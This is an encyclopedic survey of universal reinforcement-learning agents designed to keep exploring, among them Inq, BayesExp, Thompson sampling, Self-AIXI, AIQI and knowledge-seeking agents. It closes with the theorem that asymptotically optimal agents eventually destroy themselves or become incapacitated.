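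## Universal agents designed to keep exploring, 2011–2026

AIXI explores only when exploring raises its expected reward, so it can stop too soon. Since 2011, researchers have designed several agents that explore more, so that they eventually do well in every computable environment instead of only on average over a prior. Most of them, like AIXI, are far beyond what any real computer could run.

### How exploration can fade without ending

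Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, give the example of an agent that explores at step $t$ with probability $1/t$. On average, it explores about 14 times in its first million steps and only about 7 more times in the next 999 million. If each decision is independent, though, the total number of explorations grows without limit.

That is often enough to find the better of two slot machines. In a general environment, however, an agent may need to take a long run of particular actions to reach a better reward. Over its endless life, this agent can expect to explore on two steps in a row only once, since 1/(1×2) + 1/(2×3) + 1/(3×4) + … = 1. It would probably miss anything that takes several exploratory steps in a row to find, so Lattimore and Hutter made their 2011 agent explore in bursts that grow longer over time.

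Random bursts are a very inefficient way to search. With two actions, a 368-step burst has about a 1 in $10^{111}$ chance of following a particular plan. In a 2013 thesis, Tor Lattimore described BayesExp, an agent that plans its bursts. It normally takes the action that AIXI would take, but it also calculates how much it could expect to learn over its next horizon about which environment it is in. If this expected information gain exceeds a threshold, BayesExp follows the most informative plan for the whole horizon. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

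The agent's initial uncertainty limits how many bursts it can expect to make. If that uncertainty is 10 bits, the agent can expect at most 1,000 bursts that are each expected to yield at least 0.01 bits. When the threshold falls slowly enough, the bursts take up a shrinking share of the agent's time. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal (its average shortfall disappears) in both random and deterministic environments if its horizon grows more slowly than its age.

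### Thompson sampling over whole environments

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extended Thompson sampling, the old bandit rule of acting on a random draw from the posterior, to general environments. The agent draws one complete environment, follows the best policy for that environment for one horizon, then draws again. The horizon covers all but a small fraction of the agent's discounted future. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a fraction of 1 per cent, it lasts 459 steps. The fraction shrinks over time, so the horizon slowly lengthens.

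This agent does not get stuck as AIXI does in Orseau's proof, where AIXI takes action β forever even in $\nu$, the world in which α now gives a reward of 1. If the agent assigns $\nu$ a probability of one in a million, it draws $\nu$ by Thompson sampling about once in a million times and then tries α. At 459 steps per draw, the average wait is about 460 million steps.

The optimality proof uses the fact that a Bayesian agent's predictions about its own policy become accurate. The Thompson agent has a positive chance of following the best policy for any environment that remains plausible, so its predictions become accurate for all of those policies. Most environments it draws then give those policies nearly the right value, so the best policy for the drawn environment is nearly the best for the true one.

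Leike and colleagues conclude that the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean, that is, its expected shortfall at step $t$ tends to zero. It may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as their probability tends to zero. They leave open whether it is also weakly optimal, although Cohen and colleagues describe it that way.

Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal. Suppose action β gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. Taking action α twice in a row gives no reward on those two steps but may, from some unknown date, lead to higher rewards. In the true world it never does. Each failed test rules out only the worlds in which α would already have worked, so the agent keeps sampling worlds with later dates and testing again. After the first α it is committed to the second, and its value at that point is at least $(\gamma-\gamma^2)/2$ below the optimum. This shortfall is at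 least 0.045 at a discount factor of 0.9, and it recurs infinitely often.

Thompson sampling also has regret that grows more slowly than time, but only where mistakes become recoverable. An agent that has behaved badly until some late step must be able to regain nearly all the value by switching to the best policy. This condition is severe with geometric discounting, because the horizon stays fixed, so the environment would have to allow ever faster recovery. The condition is easier to meet if the horizon grows. With the discount weights $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, for example, half of an agent's remaining weight falls on the next 139 steps at step 10,000 and on the next 1,387 at step 1,000,000, so the horizon lengthens but becomes a smaller fraction of the agent's age.

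### Inq, the inquisitive agent

The Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq, which Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2019, was the first agent with a proof of strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments. Most of the time it takes AIXI's action. Otherwise it takes a step of an "expedition", the plan of a given length from which it expects the most information. At any moment it may start a new expedition or continue one that began earlier. Its chance of taking the next action of an $m$-step expedition that began $k$ steps ago is

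$$\rho(m,k)=\min\Big\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta V^{\mathrm{IG}}\Big\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information that Inq expected from the expedition when it began, and $\eta$ is a constant. The first term is a cap that keeps the chances from adding up to more than 1.

Suppose an unfamiliar arm always pays 1 or always pays 0, and set $\eta$ to 1. If the two possibilities are equally likely, pulling the arm brings 0.69 units of information (in natural logarithms), so the cap applies and Inq takes the one-step expedition with probability 1/2. If the chance that the arm pays 1 is 1/17, the expected information is 0.22 units and the probability of the expedition is also 0.22. If the chance is one in a thousand, both are about 0.008. These probabilities are the same whatever other arms are available, even if a familiar arm already pays 1 every time and the information can't increase Inq's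 reward.

Inq must decide separately at each step whether to continue an expedition, which makes long ones extremely rare.

| Steps in the expedition | Highest chance of taking its next action | Highest chance of following it throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/12 | 1/144 |
| 3 | 1/36 | 1/46,656 |
| 10 | 1/1,100 | about 1 in $10^{30}$ |

Other expeditions may call for the same actions, which raises these chances.

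Inq's prior has finite entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain. If the probability of following some informative expedition stayed above a fixed level, Inq would keep completing such expeditions and gain more than that amount. The probability of each expedition must therefore tend to zero, and so must the information Inq could gain from even the best one. Once little information is left to gain, Inq can predict the results of any plan of a given length, including plans it isn't following, and can choose a nearly optimal one.

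This can take a very long time. For one-step expeditions, the expected sum of the squared chances is at most $\eta$ times the prior's entropy, divided by the prior weight of the true environment. With two equally likely worlds and $\eta = 1$, this bound is 1.39, so on average the chance exceeds 1 per cent on at most about 13,900 steps. If the true environment has a prior weight of $2^{-100}$, the bound is at least $10^{29}$ times higher.

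The proof requires a horizon that doesn't keep growing, as with geometric discounting. Inq's predictions become accurate for plans of any fixed length, but a growing horizon might always exceed the length over which they are accurate so far. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can be strongly optimal in every computable environment.

Inq is computable only over smaller classes, such as a finite list of environments. Randomness doesn't help a computable agent match Inq across all computable environments, because an environment could compute the agent's probabilities and reward whichever action the agent is least likely to take.

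### Why the 2011 theorem does not rule Inq out

Inq's guarantee is compatible with Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 impossibility theorem because the theorem covers only deterministic policies, and Inq's policy is randomized. The guarantee includes all the environments in the theorem. The bounded horizon can't explain the difference either, since geometric discounting satisfies the conditions of both results.

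In the theorem's first environment, "up" gives a reward of 1/2 and a 29-step run of "down" gives none. A deterministic policy about to start this run is certain to complete it, so its value drops from 0.5 to 0.37 or less. A strongly optimal policy can make only finitely many such runs.

Inq's value need not drop in this way. If its chance of exploring is below one in a thousand at every coming step, its value in the first environment is at least 0.4995. This holds even after it has just taken "down" 28 times in a row, because it will probably go back to "up". Inq can therefore keep making long runs of "down" while its value approaches the optimum.

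With probability 1, Inq keeps making exploratory runs forever, although its chance of starting one at any given moment tends to zero. If it had a positive chance of making no more runs after some step $T$, it would have the same chance in a second environment that unlocks the reward only for runs after $T$, so it would not be strongly optimal there.

Choosing at random isn't enough to make an agent strongly optimal. The 2011 burst agent and the Thompson agent also choose at random, but each then sticks with its choice for many steps, and its value can drop every time it does. Leike and colleagues expected that Thompson sampling would be strongly optimal too if it drew a new environment at every step, under strong assumptions about discounting.

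### Grid-world experiments

In 2017 John Aslanides, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter used a program called AIXIjs to compare simplified versions of several of these agents in small simulated grids. Cohen and colleagues followed their conventions to test Inq against BayesExp and Thompson sampling. Each grid had one hidden dispenser, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent entered its cell. The agents had a discount factor of 0.99 but planned only six steps ahead, simulating 600 futures for each decision. Results were averages over 50 runs.

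On 10-by-10 grids, all three agents performed about equally well. On 20-by-20 grids, Inq and BayesExp were again similar, and both did better than Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the Thompson agent often drew a world whose dispenser lay beyond its planning range and then moved at random. On an open grid, an agent in a corner has 28 cells within six moves, which is 28 per cent of the smaller grid but only 7 per cent of the larger one. Inq and BayesExp always had a reason to head for the nearest unvisited cells.

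In such a world, exploring well just means visiting new cells, so the experiment tested search. It didn't include a comparison with AIXI, so it couldn't show whether the extra exploration earned more reward than Bayes-optimal planning would have.

### Self-AIXI and the swimmer who won't jump

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues replaced AIXI's planning with self-prediction. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps a mixture over environments and uses a second mixture, over policies, to predict its own behaviour. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will afterwards act as it predicts. In experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

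Self-AIXI adds no exploration of its own. Catt and colleagues aimed to show that its performance converges to AIXI's, because AIXI itself fails the stronger standards. Their proof assumes that Self-AIXI is "sensible off-policy", which roughly means that its shortfall isn't much larger after an action it doesn't normally take than after the actions it does take. They conjectured that this assumption holds except in some exotic cases.

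Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that this assumption is nearly the same as the conclusion. In Wyeth's example, suggested by a researcher known as Diffractor, an agent on an island wants to reach a better one. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0. If the agent gives itself only a 40 per cent chance of choosing to swim, jumping is worth 0.4, so it stays. It would in fact swim, but it never learns this because it never jumps. AIXI would plan the jump and the swim together. Self-AIXI's failure is a case of incomplete learning about the agent's own behaviour.

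The proof also requires the agent's class of policies to include Self-AIXI's own policy, and Catt and colleagues gave no example of such a class. Wyeth's remedy is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies this remedy to Self-AIXI and suggests that the agent resembles human planners, who plan without knowing which strategy they will follow.

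The distrust is harder to remove. Wyeth proposed a convergence theorem for agents that trust themselves enough, but later marked it as broken. In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI doesn't always converge to AIXI. Their counterexample, like the dogmatic prior, depends on choosing a particular reference computer. It also applies to agents that plan any fixed number of steps before relying on self-prediction.

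### A fixed rate of exploration

Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, avoid the problem by making their agent, AIQI, pick an action at random with a fixed probability $\tau$. Otherwise, AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted discounted reward, given how it normally behaves. It makes these predictions with a Bayesian mixture and has no model of its environment.

Because the rate is fixed, AIQI gives every sequence of actions of a given length at least some minimum probability. Its predictions about its own future become accurate overall, so their total error $x$, weighted by probability, tends to zero. The error for a plan that AIQI follows with probability $p$ is at most about $x/p$. Since $p$ never falls below that minimum, AIQI eventually predicts well even for plans it rarely follows.

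For any margin $\varepsilon$, Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value eventually comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum and stays there, if $\tau$ is at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ and its other settings are fine enough. They give no bound on how long this takes. With a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, AIQI can make at most one random choice per 10,000 steps on average. The proof then uses a horizon of 391 steps. With two actions, AIQI may have only about a 1 in $10^{1682}$ chance of following a plan that differs from its preferred action at every one of those steps.

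*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) had described information-seeking exploration as among the only known ways to learn general environments. AIQI explores with plain random choices instead, because it accepts a permanent margin of error. The share of time it spends exploring never falls. If it chooses at random once every 10,000 rounds, it still loses about 5 successes per million rounds after it has identified the better of two arms with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6. Over a trillion rounds it loses about 5 million successes, while a rule that matches the Lai–Robbins bound would lose about 135.

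AIQI needs a class of predictors that includes the correct predictor of its own behaviour, and Kim and Lee also use reflective oracles to get one. They show that if Self-AIXI explores at random at the same fixed rate, it comes within a chosen margin of the optimum without the disputed assumption, because it eventually tries actions it would otherwise avoid.

AIQI depends on its own exploration more than AIXI does, since AIXI can also learn from a history that another policy generated. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI may fail to learn optimal behaviour from such a history, because it can mistake the results of the other policy's later choices for the results of its own.

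### What the extra exploration costs

None of these agents maximises expected reward under its own prior. In the earlier example, a Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.99 abandons the ten-step test after two failures. After six failures, the next test has a 0.8 per cent chance of success, and an agent that runs it gives up 4.8 units of discounted reward for an expected gain of about 0.35. To do well in every one of those worlds, an agent must run it anyway and keep testing for as long as the tests fail.

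Thompson sampling can lose much more reward than the Bayes-optimal agent. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit in which the first arm always pays slightly less than 1, one of $n$ other arms always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. If $n$ is 1,000 and the first arm pays 0.995, the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the first arm every time and loses 5 units over 1,000 rounds. Thompson sampling tries the other arms until it finds the one that pays 1, and loses about 500 units even if it draws a new world after every pull.

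The loss can also be very small. A designer can add AIXI's mixture to the list of environments and give it a prior probability close to 1. The Thompson agent then draws the mixture almost every time and does what AIXI would do. Its expected reward is almost as high as AIXI's, and it keeps its guarantee in every environment. Kim and Lee's results also show that an agent that is strongly optimal to within a margin eventually comes within the same margin of Bayes-optimality, judged from the history it has generated. For an agent like Inq, most of the loss therefore comes early, while it is still likely to explore.

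Researchers disagree about whether Bayes-optimality or asymptotic optimality matters more. Leike and colleagues present Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's dependence on its prior, since it is optimal in a sense that doesn't depend on the prior. Catt and colleagues acknowledge the problems with Bayes-optimality but call it the best criterion now available. Hutter co-wrote both papers. The asymptotic guarantees also have a serious weakness, because an agent that must try everything will fall into traps, and the guarantees don't penalise this.

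## Agents that seek knowledge for its own sake, 2011–2026

AIXI explores only to earn reward, and Inq uses information gain only to decide when to explore. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Orseau proposed an agent whose final goal is knowledge. It needs no teacher to give it rewards and aims only to explore its whole world as well as possible.

Such an agent faces no trade-off between exploring and exploiting, because the most informative action is also the best one. The earlier example had a safe arm and a risky arm that succeeds 80 per cent of the time if good and 20 per cent if bad. A reward-seeking agent with a discount factor of 0.9 quits the risky arm after two net failures, but a knowledge-seeking agent never quits it, because it learns nothing from the safe arm.

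### Surprise and information

Orseau's original agent seeks surprise. It values an observation to which it assigned probability $p$ at $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a result with a 1 in 4 chance is worth 2 bits and a certain result is worth nothing.

In worlds without randomness, surprise and information are equal. Suppose an agent considers eight worlds equally likely, and a light will come on in only two of them. If the light comes on, the surprise is 2 bits. The observation also rules out six worlds, which reduces the agent's uncertainty from 3 bits to 1. Orseau proved that the knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizons. Lattimore and Hutter's impossibility theorem concerns reward, so it doesn't conflict with this result.

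When observations are partly random, an agent's expected surprise equals the information it expects to gain plus the noise that would remain even if it knew the true world. The table shows the two separately for the risky arm.

| Net failures so far | Chance that the arm is good | Expected surprise of the next pull (bits) | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.000 | 0.278 |
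| 2 | 5.9% | 0.787 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.723 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 0.722 | 0.000001 |

The information gained per pull falls toward zero, but the surprise levels off at 0.722 bits per pull. An agent that seeks surprise would therefore prefer a random screen to almost anything else. Eight pixels that each turn black or white at random produce 8 bits of surprise per step forever, but the agent learns nothing from them. Orseau acknowledged the problem to Muehlhauser in 2013, saying that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever.

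An agent that seeks surprise can also choose badly when its world may end. In an example from Leike, one action has a 10 per cent chance of producing an observation that would tell two worlds apart. Another has a 50 per cent chance of producing an observation that is the same in both. With either action, the world otherwise ends and the agent sees nothing. The agent's formula gives the first action 0.43 bits and the second 0.5, so the agent picks the one that can't help it work out which world it is in.

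### What the 2013 agent learns

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, replaced surprise with expected information gain. If $w(\nu)$ is the agent's probability for environment $\nu$ before an observation and $w'(\nu)$ its probability afterwards, the gain is

$$\mathrm{IG} = \sum_\nu w'(\nu)\,\log_2\frac{w'(\nu)}{w(\nu)}.$$

Random static leaves these probabilities unchanged, so it has no value to the agent. The definition works for any countable list of environments, including random ones, and for any prior.

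Orseau and colleagues show that this agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, which AIXI generally fails to do. A lemma that Cohen and colleagues later used for Inq helps explain why this agent succeeds. The information an agent expects to gain from a plan equals the average error it expects in its predictions about that plan. If the agent expects to learn almost nothing from even the most informative plan, its predictions must be nearly right for every other plan of the same length.

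While it can still learn more elsewhere, the agent also avoids inescapable traps that offer no new observations, because entering one would end its learning. Once it has learned everything it can outside, it no longer has this reason to stay out.

For the same reason, a dogmatic prior can delay this agent's exploration but should not prevent it forever if the prior has finite entropy (a limited amount of initial uncertainty). AIXI obeys the fixed policy because it keeps receiving a reward of 0.5 per step. A knowledge-seeking agent gains less and less from obeying as it learns what it can from following the policy. If the agent assigns a 91 per cent probability to hell after any departure, finding out whether the threat is real is worth up to 0.44 bits, which eventually exceeds the information it can still gain by obeying.

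When these agents consider all computable worlds, no ordinary program can carry out their plans exactly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, prove that for a finite horizon a program can find a nearly optimal choice by repeatedly revising its answer. The answer eventually stops changing, but the program can't detect when this has happened.

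### A finite amount to learn

Entropy measures the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in:

$$H(w)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu)}.$$

With four equally likely hypotheses, each contributes 1/4 × 2 bits, for a total of 2 bits. The information an agent expects from an observation equals the expected fall in this entropy. If $w_t$ stands for its beliefs after $t$ observations, the expected gains over $T$ observations add up to

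$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}[H(w_t)]-\mathbb{E}[H(w_{t+1})]\Big)=H(w_0)-\mathbb{E}[H(w_T)]\le H(w_0).$$

All the intermediate terms cancel, and entropy is never negative, so the total can't exceed the entropy of the prior. An agent with four equally likely hypotheses can gain at most 2 bits, however long it runs, and two perfect yes-or-no experiments can supply them. After that, every action is worth zero, and what the agent does depends on how it breaks ties.

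The limit applies to averages, so a single observation can still increase uncertainty. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of one of two hypotheses has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and contrary evidence that returns it to even odds raises this to 1 bit. But such increases can't raise the total information the agent expects to gain.

When evidence is noisy, the information gain may never reach exactly zero. The knowledge-seeking agent then keeps pulling the risky arm for ever smaller amounts of information, which add up to 1 bit on average. It does this only because it values only information. If it also valued reward, with each bit worth 10 units, it would give up at most 10 units of expected reward to learn whether the arm is good.

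The limit also depends on what the agent counts as a hypothesis. If "the coin is fair" is one hypothesis, an agent that is sure of it learns nothing from a toss. But if every sequence of heads and tails is a separate hypothesis, a hundred tosses provide 100 bits of information. The 2013 agent fits the first case, because it seeks information about which environment it is in, and a fair coin is a single random environment. If such an agent knows how often a changing arm switches, it has no reason to check the arm's current state. A reward-seeking agent may keep checking forever, so an agent that explores only to learn the laws of its world can stop exploring sooner than one that explores for another goal.

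### When the prior has infinite entropy

The standard universal prior has infinite entropy. It gives a world whose shortest program has $K$ bits a weight of $2^{-K}$. Suppose worlds are numbered $n = 2, 3, 4, \dots$, for example by the step at which some event happens. A program can specify $n$ briefly enough for world $n$ to have a weight of at least a constant times $1/(n(\log_2 n)^2)$. Weights of this size have a finite sum. But each world contributes its weight times at least about $\log_2 n$ to the entropy, so the contributions are at least roughly proportional to $1/(n\log_2 n)$, and their sum is infinite. This sum grows extremely slowly. If these were the only worlds and their weights had exactly these proportions, extending the list from a thousand worlds to a million would add only about 0.7 bits of entropy.

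Leike notes that with such a prior, the information an agent expects to gain over an endless future may be infinite. If several plans have infinite value, the agent can't use their totals to choose between them. To avoid this, it can discount later information, plan only a finite number of steps ahead or use a prior with finite entropy. Cohen and colleagues chose the last option for Inq, with weights proportional to $2^{-K(1+\varepsilon)}$ for some small positive $\varepsilon$. Each additional bit of program length then cuts the weight by slightly more than half, which is enough to make the entropy finite.

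An agent can gain only a finite amount of information about any particular true world, even if its prior has infinite entropy. If the true world's shortest program has 100 bits, its prior probability is about $2^{-100}$. Evidence can raise that probability to at most 1, a gain of about 100 bits. The average of this maximum gain over all worlds is infinite only because it includes ever more complicated worlds.

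### An alarm that may never ring

Rewarding information gain removes the attraction to noise, but it doesn't always favour the better-informed policy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows this with a machine whose alarm rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the first step, the agent chooses between two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine reports whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off its display. In play mode, the display stays on and shows digits that the agent controls with buttons, in colours that vary at random. The agent knows the display's rule from the start and can observe the alarm in both modes.

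Viteri and colleagues compare policies by whether the experience from one can be used to simulate the experience from another. A procedure takes a record of what happened under policy A and must produce a record with the same probabilities as if policy B had been followed from the start. The procedure may use random numbers and as long a record as it needs, but it isn't told which world is real. For any margin of error, however small, there must be a single record length that is enough in every possible world.

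A record from inspection can replace one from play if the alarm signal is copied and the digits and colours are generated from the known rule. A record from play can't replace one from inspection, because however long the alarm has been silent, the record fits both a world where it never rings and one where it rings later. Inspection would have given different answers in these two worlds, so any guess at the missing answer must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A policy that inspects with probability $s$ therefore has an unavoidable error of $(1-s)/2$.

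The table shows which mode is best under each type of reward.

| What the reward pays for | Best mode | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely seen observations | Play | Every fixed horizon of at least 64 steps |
| Observations the agent gave a low probability | Play | Every discount factor between 0 and 1 |
| Influence over what the agent will observe, called empowerment | Play | Every discount factor between 0 and 1 |
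| Information gain | Inspection | Every discount factor between 0 and 1 |

In either mode, the machine's first response gives 2 bits of surprise. In play mode, the random colours then add 1 bit at every other step, forever. An agent that maximises empowerment chooses play mode because the buttons control the digits, even though it already knows how they do so.

Information gain favours inspection only because discounting gives more weight to what the agent learns early. Viteri and colleagues give "never" a probability of 1/2, and ringing at the first, second and third opportunities probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, for an entropy of exactly 2 bits. Inspection gives the agent 1 bit at once, and listening adds another on average. An agent in play mode also gets 2 bits in the end by listening alone, and expects to have 1.993 of them after ten opportunities. Without discounting, both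 modes therefore yield the same total, although only inspection settles the question.

Whether this tie is a fault depends on the standard. After ten silent opportunities, the playing agent gives a later alarm a probability of 1 in 1,025. That may be good enough for an agent that cares about averages, but the test of Viteri and colleagues requires success in every world, including those the agent considers very unlikely. The tie would disappear if the agent allowed for a faulty machine that promises an alarm that never comes, because inspection could distinguish that world from one with an honest report of "never", while listening could not.

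### Rewards that count every improvement

A reward for learning can also encourage an agent to learn less. In another example, an agent can either see four random bits at once or see only three of them, one at a time. The table gives its total reward under four formulas that compare its beliefs before and after each observation.

| Reward for each change of belief | All four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
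|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Brier gain, the sum of squared changes in probability | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger, the sum of squared changes in the square roots of the probabilities | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute, the sum of the sizes of the changes | 1.88 | 3.00 |

Expected information gain and Brier gain depend only on the agent's initial and final beliefs, so the agent can't increase its reward by splitting the same evidence into stages. The other two measures reward each change in belief along the way, and three small updates produce more reward than one large one. In the alarm example, inspection scores higher under all four measures at every discount factor, so that example alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

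Viteri and colleagues prove that, without discounting, if an agent considers finitely many worlds and gives each a positive probability, every strict improvement in exploration increases total information gain and total Brier gain. If the least likely world has a probability of 1 per cent, an average error of 0.0001 means an error of at most 0.01 in any world. With infinitely many worlds there is no smallest probability, so the average error can be tiny even when the error in a very unlikely world is large, as in the alarm example.

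They also construct a score that counts every strict improvement for any collection of worlds. To define it, they list experiments the agent could have performed, measure how poorly the agent's actual experience substitutes for each, and subtract a weighted sum of these errors from 1. No general algorithm can calculate the score, and it doesn't make complete exploration possible where one choice rules out another. For example, if an agent's first action reveals one of two unknown bits and it can never see the other, no policy leaves the agent better informed than every alternative, and which bit matters more depends on the weights.

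The evidence that such scores help in practice is weak. In 22 small cases, Viteri and colleagues compared three-step policies that minimised the average error with policies that maximised Brier gain. On four-step tests, the error-minimising policies did better in 18 cases and worse in two. But they designed the presentation and controls after seeing these cases. In an earlier benchmark with a criterion fixed in advance, the new approach never beat Brier gain.

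Even this score has a maximum of 1. On the alarm machine, an agent reaches it by choosing inspection at the first step, and nothing it does later affects what it learns. The agent in play mode can press buttons and see new combinations of digits and colours forever, but it learns nothing from the display. An agent can keep seeking novelty even when it already understands its world and has nothing left to learn.

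## The danger of exploring forever, 2020–2026

Inq, BayesExp and the Thompson agent keep exploring to guarantee that they eventually do well in every computable environment. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), by Inq's designers Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter, proves that in most environments, an agent with this guarantee is certain to destroy itself unless it loses the ability to do so.

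### Two buttons

Suppose an agent has a green button that gives a reward of 0.5 at every press and a red button it has never tried. In one possible world, pressing red destroys the agent, which then gets 0 forever. In another, pressing red leads to a reward of 1 forever.

| | Red is fatal | Red leads to 1 forever |
|---|---|---|
| Agent never presses red | 0.5 per step, meets the standard | 0.5 per step, fails the standard |
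| Agent eventually presses red | 0 per step, meets the standard | 1 per step, meets the standard |

The standard here is asymptotic optimality, which a destroyed agent meets because no policy could do better from its position. The two worlds look the same until the agent presses red, so an agent that meets the standard in both must eventually press red with probability 1, which destroys it in the fatal world.

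Pressing red more and more rarely doesn't help. If the agent presses red with probability $1/t$ at each step $t$ from 2 onwards, its chance of surviving a million steps in the fatal world is one in a million. If it presses red with probability $1/t^2$ instead, it has a 1/2 chance of surviving forever in the fatal world, but also a 1/2 chance of never finding the better reward in the other world.

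Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* described a similar case, called Heaven and Hell, in 2000. The agent's first action brings it either maximum reward or none for the rest of its life, and it can't know which. Hutter proposed counting a wrong choice as a single error instead of a lifetime of lost reward, since the agent had too little information to choose correctly. Asymptotic optimality also allows such mistakes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* noted that an agent can achieve the weak version by steering into a trap, where the best policy is simple.

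### The theorem

Cohen, Catt and Hutter consider an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. They assume that the true environment $\mu$ contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value stays below the maximum in the long run:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} V^\pi_\mu(t) < 1 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

The assumption allows the agent to receive the maximum reward of 1 infinitely often, but not for nearly all of its horizon at a time. It is needed because an agent that was sure of near-maximal rewards forever could safely stop exploring.

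The theorem is that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event remains accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation in which a particular plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon$. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or eventually has no such opportunities left. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose the ability to destroy itself without losing many others. The theorem covers any event, so they don't need to define destruction, and the result applies equally to irreversible harm to someone else.

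The proof first shows that the agent must try every plan infinitely often in any situation it keeps returning to. Suppose it carries out some plan there only five times. Another computable environment is identical until the sixth time, after which every reward is 1. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it behaves the same in both. In the second environment, it repeatedly comes within one action of permanent maximum reward and doesn't take that action, so its shortfall never disappears, which contradicts its guarantee. This argument applies to the plan's first step, then to its first two steps, and so on up to the whole plan.

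If the plan has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving is at most 37 per cent after 100 attempts and about 0.004 per cent after 1,000. It tends to zero as the attempts continue.

A weakly optimal agent must also try everything, but only in situations that make up a lasting share of its time, so it might survive if its opportunities to destroy itself became rare enough. The three agents named above try everything even if the environment contains a heaven.

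The theorem doesn't establish how soon destruction comes. An agent may find a fatal button quickly, but it could take longer than any real machine would last to try a fatal plan that needs many precise steps.

*AIXIjs* (2017), crediting Leike, had already stated informally that an agent in an uncertain environment with traps can't be asymptotically optimal unless it explores boldly enough to eventually fall into them.

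### The assumption that every mistake can be undone

Most learning theory excludes this danger by assumption. A common assumption is ergodicity, which means that an agent can get from any state to any other. Other work regularly returns the agent to a starting state. Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that ergodicity is a riskier simplification than most. An algorithm designed for the wrong kind of random noise often performs only slightly worse, but one designed as if every mistake were reversible may fail catastrophically.

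In bandits, bounded rewards serve the same purpose because a single pull can lose only a limited amount. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove this limit. Their agent sees each situation before deciding whether to act or to abstain for a reward of 0. Acting works well in familiar situations, but the possible loss grows with distance from them. Suppose the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and acting at distance $d$ pays $1-d$. Each possible distance adds at least 1/2 to the expected loss, so an agent that acts in the first round regardless of distance has an infinite expected loss from that round alone.

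Liaw and Plaut propose an agent that acts only within a trusted region around familiar situations, and stops acting in any part of it where the evidence shows harm. If situations all come from one fixed distribution, the agent's average regret per round tends to zero. But no rule can guarantee this when every situation is so unfamiliar that one test could lose as much as a lifetime of success would gain.

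### When stopping is prudent

Irreversible mistakes also change how much a Bayes-optimal agent explores. Suppose the agent gives red a probability $p$ of paying 1 forever. If a bad press pays nothing for just one step, the agent presses red when $p$ is above about 1 per cent at a discount factor of 0.99, or about 0.1 per cent at 0.999. If a bad press is fatal, the threshold is 50 per cent at every discount factor. Patience encourages exploration when the possible loss is brief and the possible gain lasts, but it doesn't change the threshold in the fatal case because both are permanent.

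AIXI's tendency to stop exploring can therefore be an advantage. Cohen, Catt and Hutter write that AIXI may decide more exploration isn't worth the risk, and that this "seems like reasonable behavior" given their theorem.

However, a Bayes-optimal agent may stop whether or not there is any danger. The agent that gave up on the ten-step test faced no trap, and neither does the agent in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's own example, which stops for good after one late failure. Stopping only saves these agents a little reward.

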